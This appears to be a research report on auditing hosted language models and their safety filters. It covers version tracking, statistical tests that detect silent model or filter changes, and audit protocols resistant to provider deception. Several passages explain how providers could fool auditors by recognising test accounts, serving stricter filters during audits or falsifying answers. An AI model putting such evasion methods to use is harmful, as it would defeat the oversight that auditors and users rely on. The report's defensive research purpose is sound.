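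DeepSeek published a version and a date for each of these updates, so someone who knows when a test took place can look up which model it covered. If the test report gives only the name deepseek-chat, the tested model could be any of at least ten versions. Even with the date, the entry for a new model doesn't show whether DeepSeek changed any filter around it.

Snapshots are better, but the system behind one can still change. Ristea and Mavroudis studied a code that OpenAI returned with each response to identify the configuration that produced it. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 11,600 codes for each of six model names, using one account and the same prompt and settings throughout. The steadiest name, a snapshot from May 2024, returned 37 different codes, and the alias gpt-4.1 returned 223. No code accounted for more than 18.8% of the responses under any name, so two random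 responses under the same name would have had matching codes less than a fifth of the time.

The code may change with the hardware or the serving software, and OpenAI hasn't published exactly what it covers, so these changes don't show that OpenAI was changing its models or filters. But an identifier that changes this often is of little use to an auditor, who can't tell whether a change came from a new processor or a new filter threshold. Separate identifiers for the weights, the filter settings and the serving software would solve that problem. OpenAI has instead deprecated the code and left it out of its newer programming interface.

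A model's behaviour can also change a lot while its dated name stays the same. *The name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports repeated tests of one such name over twelve days, in which the model complied with 57%, 57%, 35%, 39% and then 19% of harmful requests. The post argues that the variation comes from the software around the model, so a check of the weights would miss it. It covers only one model name, so it doesn't show how common such changes are. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* proposes that researchers who rely on hosted models publish a small set of test prompts and a machine-readable provenance record with their papers, so that later readers can check whether the service has changed.

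### What providers publish

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how far public information lets an outsider follow the chain. Its Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions about topics such as version names, release notes and safety evaluations. Abraham and Bucknall applied it to nine companies that offer their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and used four further questions for seven hosts, which run models for customers.

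One person scored the companies and linked every score to a source, citing more than 270 pieces of evidence. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores. Where every company scored zero on a question, they searched again for a counterexample. Nobody independently scored the companies a second time, so it is unknown how often two raters would agree. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8.

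The individual answers are more informative than the totals.

| What the company does | Companies (of nine) |
|---|---|
| Uses dated or versioned model names | 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Documents a way to stay on one fixed snapshot | 5 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the evaluated snapshot in a form that users can call | 1, partly |
| Lets an outsider match a response to the evaluation of that version | 0 |
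| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 |

Anthropic partly documents which version it tested. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 identifies the final released snapshot as the one evaluated, but some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including variants without safeguards. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can call a snapshot named gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card doesn't state which snapshot produced the results.

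The last row of the table matters especially for filters, because without that link outsiders can't tell which policy the testers applied when they measured a published miss rate. Only two of the nine companies flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes. None of the seven that run both a chatbot and a programming interface disclosed which snapshot the chatbot was using.

The same model name can also come with different filters on different hosts. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own interface doesn't have. Only one of the seven hosts, Together AI, published the numerical precision at which it runs each model.

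Another host, Replicate, lets customers choose an exact version. It identifies deployments by a hash of their contents and keeps old versions available, so a tester who records the hash can request the same version months later. An example in Replicate's documentation includes the 64-character hash in the request. For Replicate's "official models", however, customers send only a name. Customers also have to trust that Replicate runs the version they asked for, because they receive only the output. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that links are missing elsewhere mostly because of what services choose to expose, not because of technical limits. That seems right for model files, but hashing the whole configuration of a large filter service, including its exemptions and staged rollouts, would take more work.

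*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reached a similar result with 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts). A complete chain between the evaluated and served versions required a versioned name for the evaluated system, a user-visible identifier for the served version, and a clear account of which changes lead to a new evaluation or narrow the earlier safety claims. No provider's public documentation met all three conditions.

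The study also included four small tests on live systems. One covered answers that steer the user somewhere safer without refusing, which a count of refusals would miss. Another compared DeepSeek V3 across endpoints, a third compared languages within one deployment, and the last repeated fixed requests over 30 days. Behaviour could vary with the type of response, the endpoint, the language and the date. Because outsiders couldn't tie the systems to particular versions, the researchers couldn't tell whether a difference came from the model, a filter or the hosting. The tests illustrate the problem but are too narrow to show how often it occurs.

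Both studies measured what companies publish, so a provider might keep a perfect internal log and still score zero. Abraham and Bucknall warn against reading a low score as evidence of misconduct. Still, how long the gap at Anthropic went unnoticed gives some reason to doubt that internal records are that good. Most of the scorecard's questions concern models, and only one mentions safety filters by name, so a company could improve its score considerably without making it any easier to find out which filter was running.

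### Publishing identifiers or showing them to auditors

If providers published an identifier for each filter release, researchers could tell whether an old finding still applied, and investigators could reconstruct incidents. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's chatbot Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. Regulators opened proceedings, but according to Ristea and Mavroudis it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed as the fix.

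Publishing filter identifiers could also help attackers, who would know when a filter had changed and could immediately retry everything that had failed before. If each response carried the identifier of the filter that screened it, a response without one would reveal an unfiltered route. It is uncertain how much this would help attackers in practice, because they can already detect some changes by resending the same requests every day. Publishing each identifier a month late would remove part of the advantage, since attackers could no longer use the identifiers to learn of a change as it happened. Researchers could still match old tests to versions.

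An attacker can sometimes work out the contents of a small file from its published hash. Suppose a settings file contains only a threshold with two decimal places. There are 101 possible values from 0.00 to 1.00, so an attacker who knows the file's format could hash all of them and see which one matches the published hash. The provider can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it and giving that number only to the auditor. Attackers then can't learn anything useful about the threshold from the public hash, and the provider still can't later claim that the file contained a different value.

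Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to object to the cost of compliance, greater exposure to audits and losing the freedom to make changes quietly. Six of the nine companies they studied also have terms of service that ban benchmarking or restrict competing uses in ways that could cover benchmarking. An outsider who tested the service to make up for missing records could therefore be breaking the contract.

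Confidential disclosure avoids most of the security risk. The provider would give the auditor the full configuration, the log of what its servers loaded, and coverage figures for each product. The public would get only a release identifier and the dates on which the audit's findings applied. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes more sensitive material than this, including unreleased filters and internal policies, so secrecy alone is a weak reason to refuse an auditor these records. The public would have to trust the auditor's reading of them. The auditor would also need continuing access, since a log inspected in March doesn't show which filter is running in June.

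## Can outside queries reveal that the filter has changed?

People who can't see a provider's records can resend old test inputs to the service and check whether the results differ. For language models, such tests now detect many changes for a few cents. Filters are harder to monitor because many reveal only whether a message got through. A detected change also doesn't prove that the filter got worse, since new hardware or a different system prompt can alter a service's answers.

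### Setting up the test

An auditor needs answers from both the audited version and the live service. Reusing answers saved during the audit avoids querying the audited version again, but the service's hardware and software may have changed since then. If the provider still runs the audited version somewhere, the auditor can avoid this problem by querying both versions on the same day.

The auditor then computes a statistic that grows as the two sets of answers differ more, and reports a change if it exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on how many false accusations (reports of a change when nothing relevant has changed) the auditor will accept. A rate of 5% may be acceptable for a single audit, but an hourly test at that rate would produce about 438 false accusations a year, so continuous monitoring needs a much stricter threshold.

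### A two-sample test, step by step

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checked whether companies hosting Meta's open Llama models were running the weights Meta had released. Much of the later work starts from its test. Language models choose their words partly at random, so even identical copies give different answers to the same prompt. The test therefore compares many answers from the hosted model with many from the released weights.

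Suppose a prompt asks for the next word of a sentence, and the four saved answers are all "bank" while the four new answers are all "firm". The auditor adds the share of matching pairs within the saved answers (1) to the share within the new answers (also 1), then subtracts twice the share of matching pairs between the two sets (0), which gives a statistic of 2. If both sets came from the same model, answers would match across the sets about as often as within them, and the statistic would be near zero.

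To find out how often chance would produce a statistic of 2, the auditor divides the eight answers into two groups of four in every possible way. Only two of the 70 divisions separate the "banks" from the "firms" and give a 2. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 3%, and at a 5% threshold the auditor reports a change. If the saved answers had been three "banks" and one "firm", and the new answers one "bank" and three "firms", the statistic would have been 0.25. At least that large a value occurs in 34 of the 70 divisions, so the auditor would have had no reason to suspect a change.

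Gao and colleagues applied the same idea to longer answers by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. Their main test used 25 unfinished Wikipedia passages, with an average of ten answers to each. In trials with known changes, such as quantization, the test had a median power of 77.4%. It could also detect that a model had received extra training on code, even though the prompts were unrelated to code.

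In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each one company's connection to one model, and found that 11 gave different answers from Meta's weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from the original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

Many hosts legitimately store weights with 16 bits instead of 32, so the test compared each endpoint with both the 16-bit and 32-bit versions and flagged it only if it differed from both. Later work had to allow for many more legitimate differences.

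### Changed models and changed settings

Newer tests need much shorter answers. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models, serve the models they claim to. The prompts ask the model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. The researchers saved 1,000 answers to each of five prompts from a trusted copy of each model. An audit then collects 50 answers to each prompt from the relay, for a total of 250 requests.

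Each of 16 models was passed off as each of the other 15, giving 240 pairs. Even for the hardest pair to tell apart, the average p-value was about 0.005. For the four models studied in more detail, more than 99.5% of the test's decisions were correct, and an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

The same test can also reject a relay that serves the right model with a different system prompt or different settings. This may be useful to an auditor who wants to detect any change, but someone who uses the result to accuse the relay of swapping the model could easily be wrong.

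*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the rate of such false accusations against services that sell coding agents. An honest provider may turn off a model's reasoning, add a system prompt or use official lower-precision weights. Lu and colleagues listed nine legitimate configurations of the open model Qwen3.5-27B and audited honest services that used them. They falsely accused 68.6% of the services when they compared the evidence only with the default configuration, and 1.4% when they compared the same evidence with all nine.

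Averaged over the study's open models, the single comparison's false accusation rate rose from 23.7% with one batch of tasks to 37.0% with four. This happened because an honest service with different settings behaves differently from the reference, and a larger sample is more likely to reveal the difference.

Ignoring small differences did not help either. Three honest configurations differed more from the default than three altered versions of the model did, so a tolerance wide enough to accept every honest configuration missed all three altered versions.

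### Testing against a list of allowed configurations

CertClaim instead has the provider list the allowed configurations in its claim, as a "deployment contract". The auditor runs the genuine model in each configuration and saves the results, then compares the service with each configuration separately. The auditor rejects the claim only if the service differs from every configuration on the list.

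This rule keeps the chance of falsely accusing an honest service at or below 5%, however long the list is and however much evidence the auditor has. An honest service uses one of the listed configurations, and the comparison with that one has at most a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference. The auditor can't reject the service's claim unless that comparison finds a difference.

CertClaim uses several kinds of evidence, including how the agent works through a task and how it answers separate test questions. A single allowed configuration has to account for all of it. Otherwise, a substitute could pass by resembling one allowed configuration on the task and another on the test questions.

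Lu and colleagues found no clear breach of the 5% limit in any of 18 combinations of model, agent software and tasks. CertClaim detected an average of 97% of substitutes when false accusations were held to 1%. It did worst on models made by blending the genuine weights with those of a closely related model.

The guarantee assumes that an honest provider uses one listed configuration throughout the audit. A provider in the middle of a staged rollout uses two, so an auditor could falsely accuse it even if both are on the list.

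*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with honest variation differently. The auditor runs a copy of the claimed model and calculates how surprising each of the service's answers would be if that model had written it. A change of settings tends to make all the answers more surprising or all of them less surprising, so the method first adjusts for any shift shared by the whole batch. It then counts the answers that are still over three standard deviations more surprising than expected.

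To set the limit on this count, the auditor simulates honest audits under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, the auditor finds the count that honest audits exceed at most 5% of the time, and uses the largest as the limit. On 26 real endpoints that appeared to be honest, the highest rate of false accusations was 6.9%. That is above 5%, probably because the simulations didn't reproduce every provider's settings, but within the 10% that the study allowed.

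An unchanged model's answers also depend on the conversation so far. In *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026), Google's Gemma model gave 3 as its "random" digit 94% of the time in new conversations, but gave 7 in 77% of cases after a long one. A test calibrated on new conversations wrongly flagged the unchanged Gemma in every long session.

Tian solved this by sending the same conversation to the official model at the same time and ranking the relay's reply among the official ones. With four official replies, an honest relay's reply has a 1 in 5 chance of being the least typical. Four such results in a row would happen by chance once in 625 times. On two commercial models, the method had a false-accusation rate of 5.6% and detected 81% of substitutions after four turns. An auditor testing a filter that reads earlier messages should likewise resend whole conversations.

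The list of allowed configurations should be much shorter for a safety filter than for a model. A relay that changes a sampling setting is still serving the model it advertised, but a provider that raises a filter's threshold has changed what the filter blocks. The list should therefore contain only configurations whose miss rates the auditor has measured. A pass then supports only the claim that the live filter's miss rate is no higher than the highest rate on the list. If the list for the hypothetical filter described earlier includes thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8, a live filter that matches one of them could miss 12% of harmful inputs rather than 5%.

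### When only part of the traffic changes

A provider may send only some requests to a different model, just as a staged rollout sends only some requests to a new filter. Partial switches like these greatly weaken the test that Gao and colleagues used. If a share *ε* of the answers comes from the new version, the expected statistic is *ε*² times its value after a complete switch, so a 20% share gives only 4% of the full value.

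In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from large Llama models with answers from 8-bit copies. When 20% of the answers came from the copy, the test flagged a change about 5% of the time, no more often than it would by chance. For smaller models, it usually missed even a complete switch to the copy.

Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to distinguish the original models' text from that of their quantized copies, but the classifiers were right only about half the time. The researchers concluded that no software-only method was both widely applicable and reliable against a determined provider.

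Newer methods do better on partial switches because they look for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. The expected number of such answers grows in proportion to *ε*, not *ε*². The table shows how often API-TAIL detected four substitutes for Qwen3.8-27B, using 200 requests with ordinary user settings.

| Substitute | 5% of answers switched | 10% switched | 25% switched |
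|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows show the same model served by different companies, so how a company serves a substitute can matter as much as which model it is. Doubling the requests to 400 still didn't make the developer's version detectable at a 10% switch. In 13 of the study's 16 combinations, *API-TAIL* detected a 10% switch at least 69% of the time.

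CertClaim also detected many partial switches. With one batch of tasks and about a quarter of the traffic switched, its detection rate ranged from 71% to 100% depending on the claimed model.

An auditor can sometimes estimate what share of a service's answers come from a substitute model. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) ask the service for random numbers or strings and count the answers that are unusual for the claimed model. Suppose 2% of the claimed model's answers are unusual and 50% of the substitute's are. If 16.4% of the service's answers are unusual, the estimated share from the substitute is (0.164 − 0.02)/(0.50 − 0.02), or 30%.

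For pairs of models that differed enough to make the test practical, the test detected a switch of 30% of the traffic 85% of the time on average, with a false-accusation rate of 1.7%. It estimated the switched share to within about 4 percentage points when the substitute was a model the researchers had already sampled. Before the audit begins, the test also calculates how many requests it will need, so an auditor can learn then if a small switch would take too many requests to detect.

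An auditor who has saved decisions from both versions could use the same calculation to estimate how far a filter rollout has gone. But if the provider assigns versions by account, the auditor needs 29 accounts to have a 95% chance of encountering a version used for 10% of accounts.

### What a blocked message reveals

These methods rely on the many small choices a language model makes as it writes, but a filter makes only one decision per input. If the audited version blocks an input with probability *a* and the live version blocks it with probability *b*, the expected value of Gao and colleagues' statistic for that input is 2(*a* − *b*)². For a filter that always makes the same decision on the same input, this is 2 if the versions disagree and 0 if they agree. The average over all inputs is then twice the disagreement rate, so the auditor can simply count disagreements instead.

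Even that count can be hard to get from outside, because the auditor may be unable to tell a blocked message from a refusal by the model. In the earlier example of a model that refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests, five harmful answers got past a filter with a 5% miss rate. If the miss rate doubles to 10%, ten get past, so the outcome changes for only five requests in 1,000.

An auditor would need about 1,600 harmful requests to have an 80% chance of detecting this change in the filter, even if every changed decision were a new miss. With a model that answers everything, about 160 would be enough. If the provider updates the model so that it refuses less often, more harmful answers will get out even though the filter hasn't changed.

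Sometimes an answer reveals that the filter has acted, as when Claude Fable 5.1 passes a blocked request to an older model. If the service doesn't announce the switch, an auditor might infer it from the writing. Earlier work that Cai and colleagues cite was about 98% accurate at identifying which of several models had written a text, but only about 80% accurate at telling a larger model from a smaller one in the same series.

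### What scores and logs add

Some language-model services return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. An auditor can use these much like a filter's scores. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent services the letter "x" every hour, requested one token in reply, and compared the average log-probabilities from one day to the next.

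Such an arbitrary input works because fine-tuning or quantization usually changes weights throughout the model. In controlled trials, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. To limit false accusations, they required a jump of at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average. They asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details, so the researchers couldn't learn whether those companies had changed the model or only the software that runs it. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, returned log-probabilities.

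If a filter returned its scores, an auditor could monitor it in much the same way with a few harmless messages. A retrained or quantized classifier would probably score at least some of them slightly differently. But raising the threshold wouldn't change the scores, so the auditor would still need to check decisions. The table compares what an auditor could learn about several changes from each kind of access.

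| Change | Outcomes visible to users | Scores | Provider's logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold raised from 0.5 to 0.8 | Messages scoring between 0.5 and 0.8 now get through | No change | The new setting, if the provider logs it |
| Classifier quantized | A few decisions change, mostly near the threshold | Small shifts on many messages | A different weights file |
| New product left unconnected | Nothing is blocked on that product | No scores from that product | Fewer messages screened than answered |
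| Model refuses less, filter unchanged | More harmful answers get out | No change on fixed test messages | More answers blocked |

A dedicated test endpoint could return the score and show which layer blocked a message. An auditor could send the same messages to it and to the live service, and investigate any difference in outcome.

Researchers were monitoring classification services before language models became common. According to Chauvin and colleagues, a 2022 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou found significant shifts in a third of the machine-learning services it tested. Services that score text for toxicity, which websites use for moderation, raise the same concern. Gao and colleagues warn that unstable services make results hard to reproduce, citing a 2023 paper by Pozzobon and colleagues on the use of toxicity-scoring services in research.

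### Inputs near the threshold

An auditor who sees only the filter's decisions can learn the most from inputs that score close to its threshold. Suppose a message's average score is 0.500, exactly the threshold, and rounding on busy servers makes the score vary with a standard deviation of about 0.001. The filter blocks the message about half the time. If a new version lowers the average score by 0.002, the filter blocks it only about 2% of the time.

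If the auditor sends the message ten times, the old version has a 1 in 1,024 chance of letting it through every time, while the new version has a 79% chance. Ten requests would therefore usually be enough to detect a shift of 0.002, provided the rounding varies independently between them. The auditor would learn nothing from a message that scores 0.900, because both versions would block it every time.

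In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for language models. They set the model to choose its most probable next token and looked for "border inputs", where two tokens are almost equally probable. A tiny change in the weights can change which of the two the model chooses, but it will almost never change the choice when one token is much more probable than the rest. Their test needs only 15 one-token answers, three to each of five inputs, and costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only the model's text output.

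Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days revealed eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the host Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion.

An auditor who saved the audit scores can easily pick out messages that scored near the filter's threshold. Many could be harmless, such as a chemistry student's question that scored 0.49, because the test only has to reveal that scores have moved. The auditor should keep the list private, since it would show attackers which messages are borderline.

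A changed decision on a borderline message is a poor measure of safety, because a harmless rounding difference on new hardware could change many of these decisions while leaving the miss rate almost the same. An auditor who sees such a change should run a larger set of harmful inputs, chosen without regard to their scores, and measure how many the filter now misses.

### Permission to send harmful requests

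To measure the miss rate, an auditor must send harmful requests, but sending many of them from an ordinary account can lead to stricter blocking or a ban. The auditor may then measure a stricter filter than a new user would encounter, or have no account left to test with.

An auditor therefore needs an account that the provider has authorised for the purpose, with automatic bans and escalating restrictions switched off but the ordinary filter left on. The provider could accidentally switch off the filter too, as Anthropic did for its contractors. To check, the auditor can send harmless borderline messages from the authorised account and several ordinary ones. If the filter blocks them at different rates, the authorised account probably isn't getting the public configuration.

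A provider can also help before deployment. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a method in which an auditor assigns each model a secret set of words. The auditor trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words more often in the reasoning summaries that users see. The auditor can later check a published summary for the words without access to the provider's logs. However, if separate software writes the summary, the check doesn't show which model wrote the answer.

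A filter provider could adapt this idea by making each release answer an agreed harmless message with a different secret code. The code would help an auditor follow a rollout across accounts and products. But an engineer could change the filter's threshold without changing the secret code.

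## What if the provider shows the auditor a different filter on purpose?

A provider that wanted to deceive an auditor could run a strict filter on the auditor's test endpoint and a cheaper or looser one for everyone else. AI companies have attributed the documented gaps in their filters to configuration faults. The clearest case of deliberate deception comes from the car industry, where Volkswagen sold diesel cars that behaved differently when regulators tested them.

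### Volkswagen's two modes

US regulators tested a car's exhaust by running the car through published schedules of speeds on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised these schedules. The car's emissions of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, stayed within the legal limit during a test but reached up to 40 times the limit on the road, where the software cut back the emission controls.

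About 590,000 cars in the US had Volkswagen's software for detecting emissions tests, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 2014 Volkswagen refined the detection and installed it in existing cars through a software update, telling regulators and customers that the update dealt with durability and emissions. A filter provider's release notes can also misstate what an update does.

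Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. They fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them over five routes in California (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). They didn't name the makers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two worst as Volkswagens.

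| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road | In the standard laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| B (Volkswagen) | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| C | Within the limit, except about 10 times the limit on a hilly route | Not tested |

Car A therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. The road tests started with a warm engine, which should have lowered emissions. The engineers found one technical cause of higher emissions, the car's cleaning of its soot filter, but emissions rose by only 19% to 90% during cleaning, which can't account for most of the gap.

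A week after EPA accused Volkswagen in September 2015, Bunker (2015), in the letter *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, warned carmakers to expect extra tests under conditions that drivers could reasonably meet in normal use, and reminded them that they must supply production cars on request. An EPA official said the agency wouldn't tell carmakers what the extra tests were, according to *EPA to Test Other Diesels*.

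Since September 2017, new car models in the EU have had to pass a road test, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023). To allow for measurement error, emissions on the road may be up to a set multiple of the laboratory limit. The EU has lowered that multiple from 2.1 to 1.1, which cut the ceiling for a diesel car from 168 to 88 milligrams per kilometre. The centre tested about 90 cars approved under the new rules, and all met the road limits. Many older diesels had emitted up to several grams per kilometre.

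A road test also has rules that a carmaker can design for. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) warns that cars may be clean within the range of conditions the test allows but dirty outside it. It suggests testing cars already in use under conditions outside that range. A provider can likewise tune a safety filter to a public test set.

### What a manipulation-proof audit would guarantee

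Computer scientists have studied how much an audit can establish when the provider can change its system afterwards. Most of this work concerns fairness audits, in which the auditor compares how often a model approves people from two groups. An audit is manipulation-proof if the provider can't switch to a model that changes the gap in approval rates by much without contradicting the answers it gave the auditor.

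*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the provider declares what type of model it uses and answers truthfully during the audit. The provider may then switch to any other model of that type that gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. The auditor could detect a changed answer by asking the question again.

Suppose 20 people apply for a loan, ten from each of two groups. The auditor asks about two people from each group, and the model approves one from each, so the measured gap is zero. The provider then switches to a model that gives the same four answers but approves the other eight people in one group and rejects the other eight in the other. The approval rates are 90% and 10%, a gap of 80 percentage points. The provider could have favoured the other group instead, so the audit's answers are consistent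 with gaps from −80 to +80 points.

Godinot and colleagues prove a general formula for the width of this range. If the auditor checks a share *a* of one group and *b* of the other, and the model can produce any combination of answers, the width is

2 − *a* − *b*

In the example this is 2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.6, or 160 points. Only the number of people checked in each group matters. No strategy for choosing them beats random sampling, because the auditor can't use one answer from such a flexible model to infer the others. A similar result holds for models that can fit any audit set of moderate size and still make few errors elsewhere, as many large models can.

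An auditor can learn much more from each query when the filter is simple. Suppose the auditor knows that a filter applies one threshold to 10,000 inputs, and already has their scores. The auditor could find where blocking starts with 14 queries, halving the range each time, and would then know all 10,000 decisions. If the filter could produce any combination of decisions, 14 queries would reveal only the decisions on those 14 inputs.

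The experiments covered four kinds of model and three datasets, with a tenth of each dataset audited. On the two larger datasets, a provider using simple linear models could do little to manipulate the result. With the most flexible models, the provider could manipulate it by close to the maximum amount on two of the three datasets.

A safety filter built on a neural network, with a list of exemptions around it, is flexible in this sense. If it blocks all 100 harmful inputs that an auditor draws from a list of 10,000, its miss rate on the full list could be anywhere from 0% to 99%. Someone would have to build the worst case deliberately. If the provider is honest and the filter stays the same, a random sample of 100 still gives a reasonable estimate. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than the ability to send queries.

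### Testing without being recognised

A provider can also give false answers during the audit if it recognises the auditor's questions. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to search for scam advertisements, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the scam advertisements it found. The regulators' results improved without Meta having to screen all its advertisements.

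An obvious defence is to test without warning, from accounts that look like anyone else's. But regulators usually have to notify a platform before an audit, according to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025). Fairness auditors can at least send requests that look ordinary, such as loan applications, but safety auditors have to send harmful requests, which are rare and conspicuous. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, an auditor sending 100 harmful requests would have to send 100,000 requests in all to look like an average user.

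The auditor doesn't have to look like an average user, because real attackers also send many harmful requests. If the provider is stricter with every account that does so, the audit still measures the filter that attackers face. A dishonest provider gains more by recognising the auditor's account or test endpoint. An authorised account protects the auditor from bans, but it is also the easiest account for the provider to treat differently.

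Auditors can check for this by doing most of their testing on the authorised account and repeating a random part of it from undeclared ones. Suppose the auditor's filter misses 5% of harmful inputs, and the users' filter misses those plus another 7%. With 42 repeated harmful inputs, the auditor has a 95% chance of seeing at least one that is blocked on the authorised account but not on an ordinary one. If the model itself refuses nine in ten of the requests, the auditor needs about 430 inputs for the same chance. A provider could agree to such checks in advance without learning which accounts the auditor will use, so the auditor would have permission to run them.

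### Knowing what answers to expect

An auditor who knows roughly what honest answers look like can notice when a provider's answers differ from them. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues give the auditor a set of examples with known correct answers. If the provider gets more of these wrong than a good model should, the auditor suspects that the answers were altered.

The auditor has to keep the examples private, because a provider that knew them could choose answers that are both fair and close enough to the expected ones. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that such answers always exist under their assumptions. Even when the examples are private, a provider can falsify some answers, because the auditor has to allow for the errors an honest model makes. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 examples, 500 from each group, and tolerates 150 errors. A provider whose model makes 100 errors can falsify 50 more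 answers and stay within the limit. If all 50 concern one group, they can shift its approval rate by 10 percentage points.

In experiments on photographs of celebrities and US census data, providers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. When the auditor used 5,000 examples instead of 100, the hidden gap fell almost to zero for one easy task, recognising whether a person is smiling. In the other cases, some of the gap stayed hidden however many examples the auditor used.

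This defence works poorly for a filter's miss rate, because a provider that falsely reports blocking every harmful input gives the answers the auditor hopes to see. It has the same weakness in fairness audits, where it can't detect any manipulation if the auditor's own examples show no gap.

Harmless inputs are more useful for detecting this. If the provider uses a stricter filter for the audit, it will probably also block more harmless requests than users' complaints and the provider's own statistics would suggest. This check would fail if the provider gave special treatment only to the harmful test inputs.

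### Hiding the checked answers in a larger set

In the protocol that Godinot and colleagues published in August 2026, the provider knows all the possible questions but can't see which answers the auditor reads. The provider and auditor agree on a large set of inputs, and the provider records its model's decision on each. The provider then sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the decisions, which works like a hash and prevents the provider from changing them later. The auditor looks up a random sample of the decisions through private information retrieval, a technique for reading a database entry without revealing which one.

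Suppose the provider's decisions on four inputs are 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means "block", and the auditor wants to look up the third. The auditor encrypts the numbers 0, 0, 1 and 0 and sends them to the provider. The provider multiplies each decision by the matching encrypted number and adds the results, which gives an encrypted 1. The provider can do this arithmetic without being able to read the numbers, and only the auditor can decrypt the total. The researchers found that a lookup in a database big enough for about a million yes-or-no decisions took about a thousandth of a second.

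Suppose a filter misses 12% of harmful inputs, and it passes the audit if it misses at most five of 100. If the provider knows which 100 the auditor will check, it has to falsify only about seven decisions. If those 100 are hidden among 10,000 harmful inputs, the provider can't tell which of the filter's 1,200 misses will be checked. Falsifying 700 of them would lower the reported miss rate to 5%, but the filter would still fail the audit 38% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, the provider would have to falsify about 940.

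The protocol needs canaries to catch these false answers. A canary is an input for which the auditor already knows the true decision, perhaps from having sent it to the public service. If the provider has falsified a share *s* of the decisions and fails to recognise a canary with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *k* canaries exposes it is

1 − (1 − *qs*)^*k*

With 20 randomly chosen canaries that the provider can't recognise, this chance is 77% if the provider knows the 100 checked inputs and 86% if they are hidden. Hiding the inputs greatly increases the number of false answers, but the chance depends on their share, which rises only from 7% to 9.4%.

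The paper's own results have the same pattern. Godinot and colleagues calculated how many answers a provider would have to falsify to hide half of its unfairness, and how often 50 canaries would detect the falsification. They assumed the provider fails to recognise a canary 80% of the time.

| Data and groups compared | False answers, ordinary audit | False answers, hidden audit | Caught, ordinary audit | Caught, hidden audit |
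|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted reoffending, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Predicted reoffending, by gender | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit-card default, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
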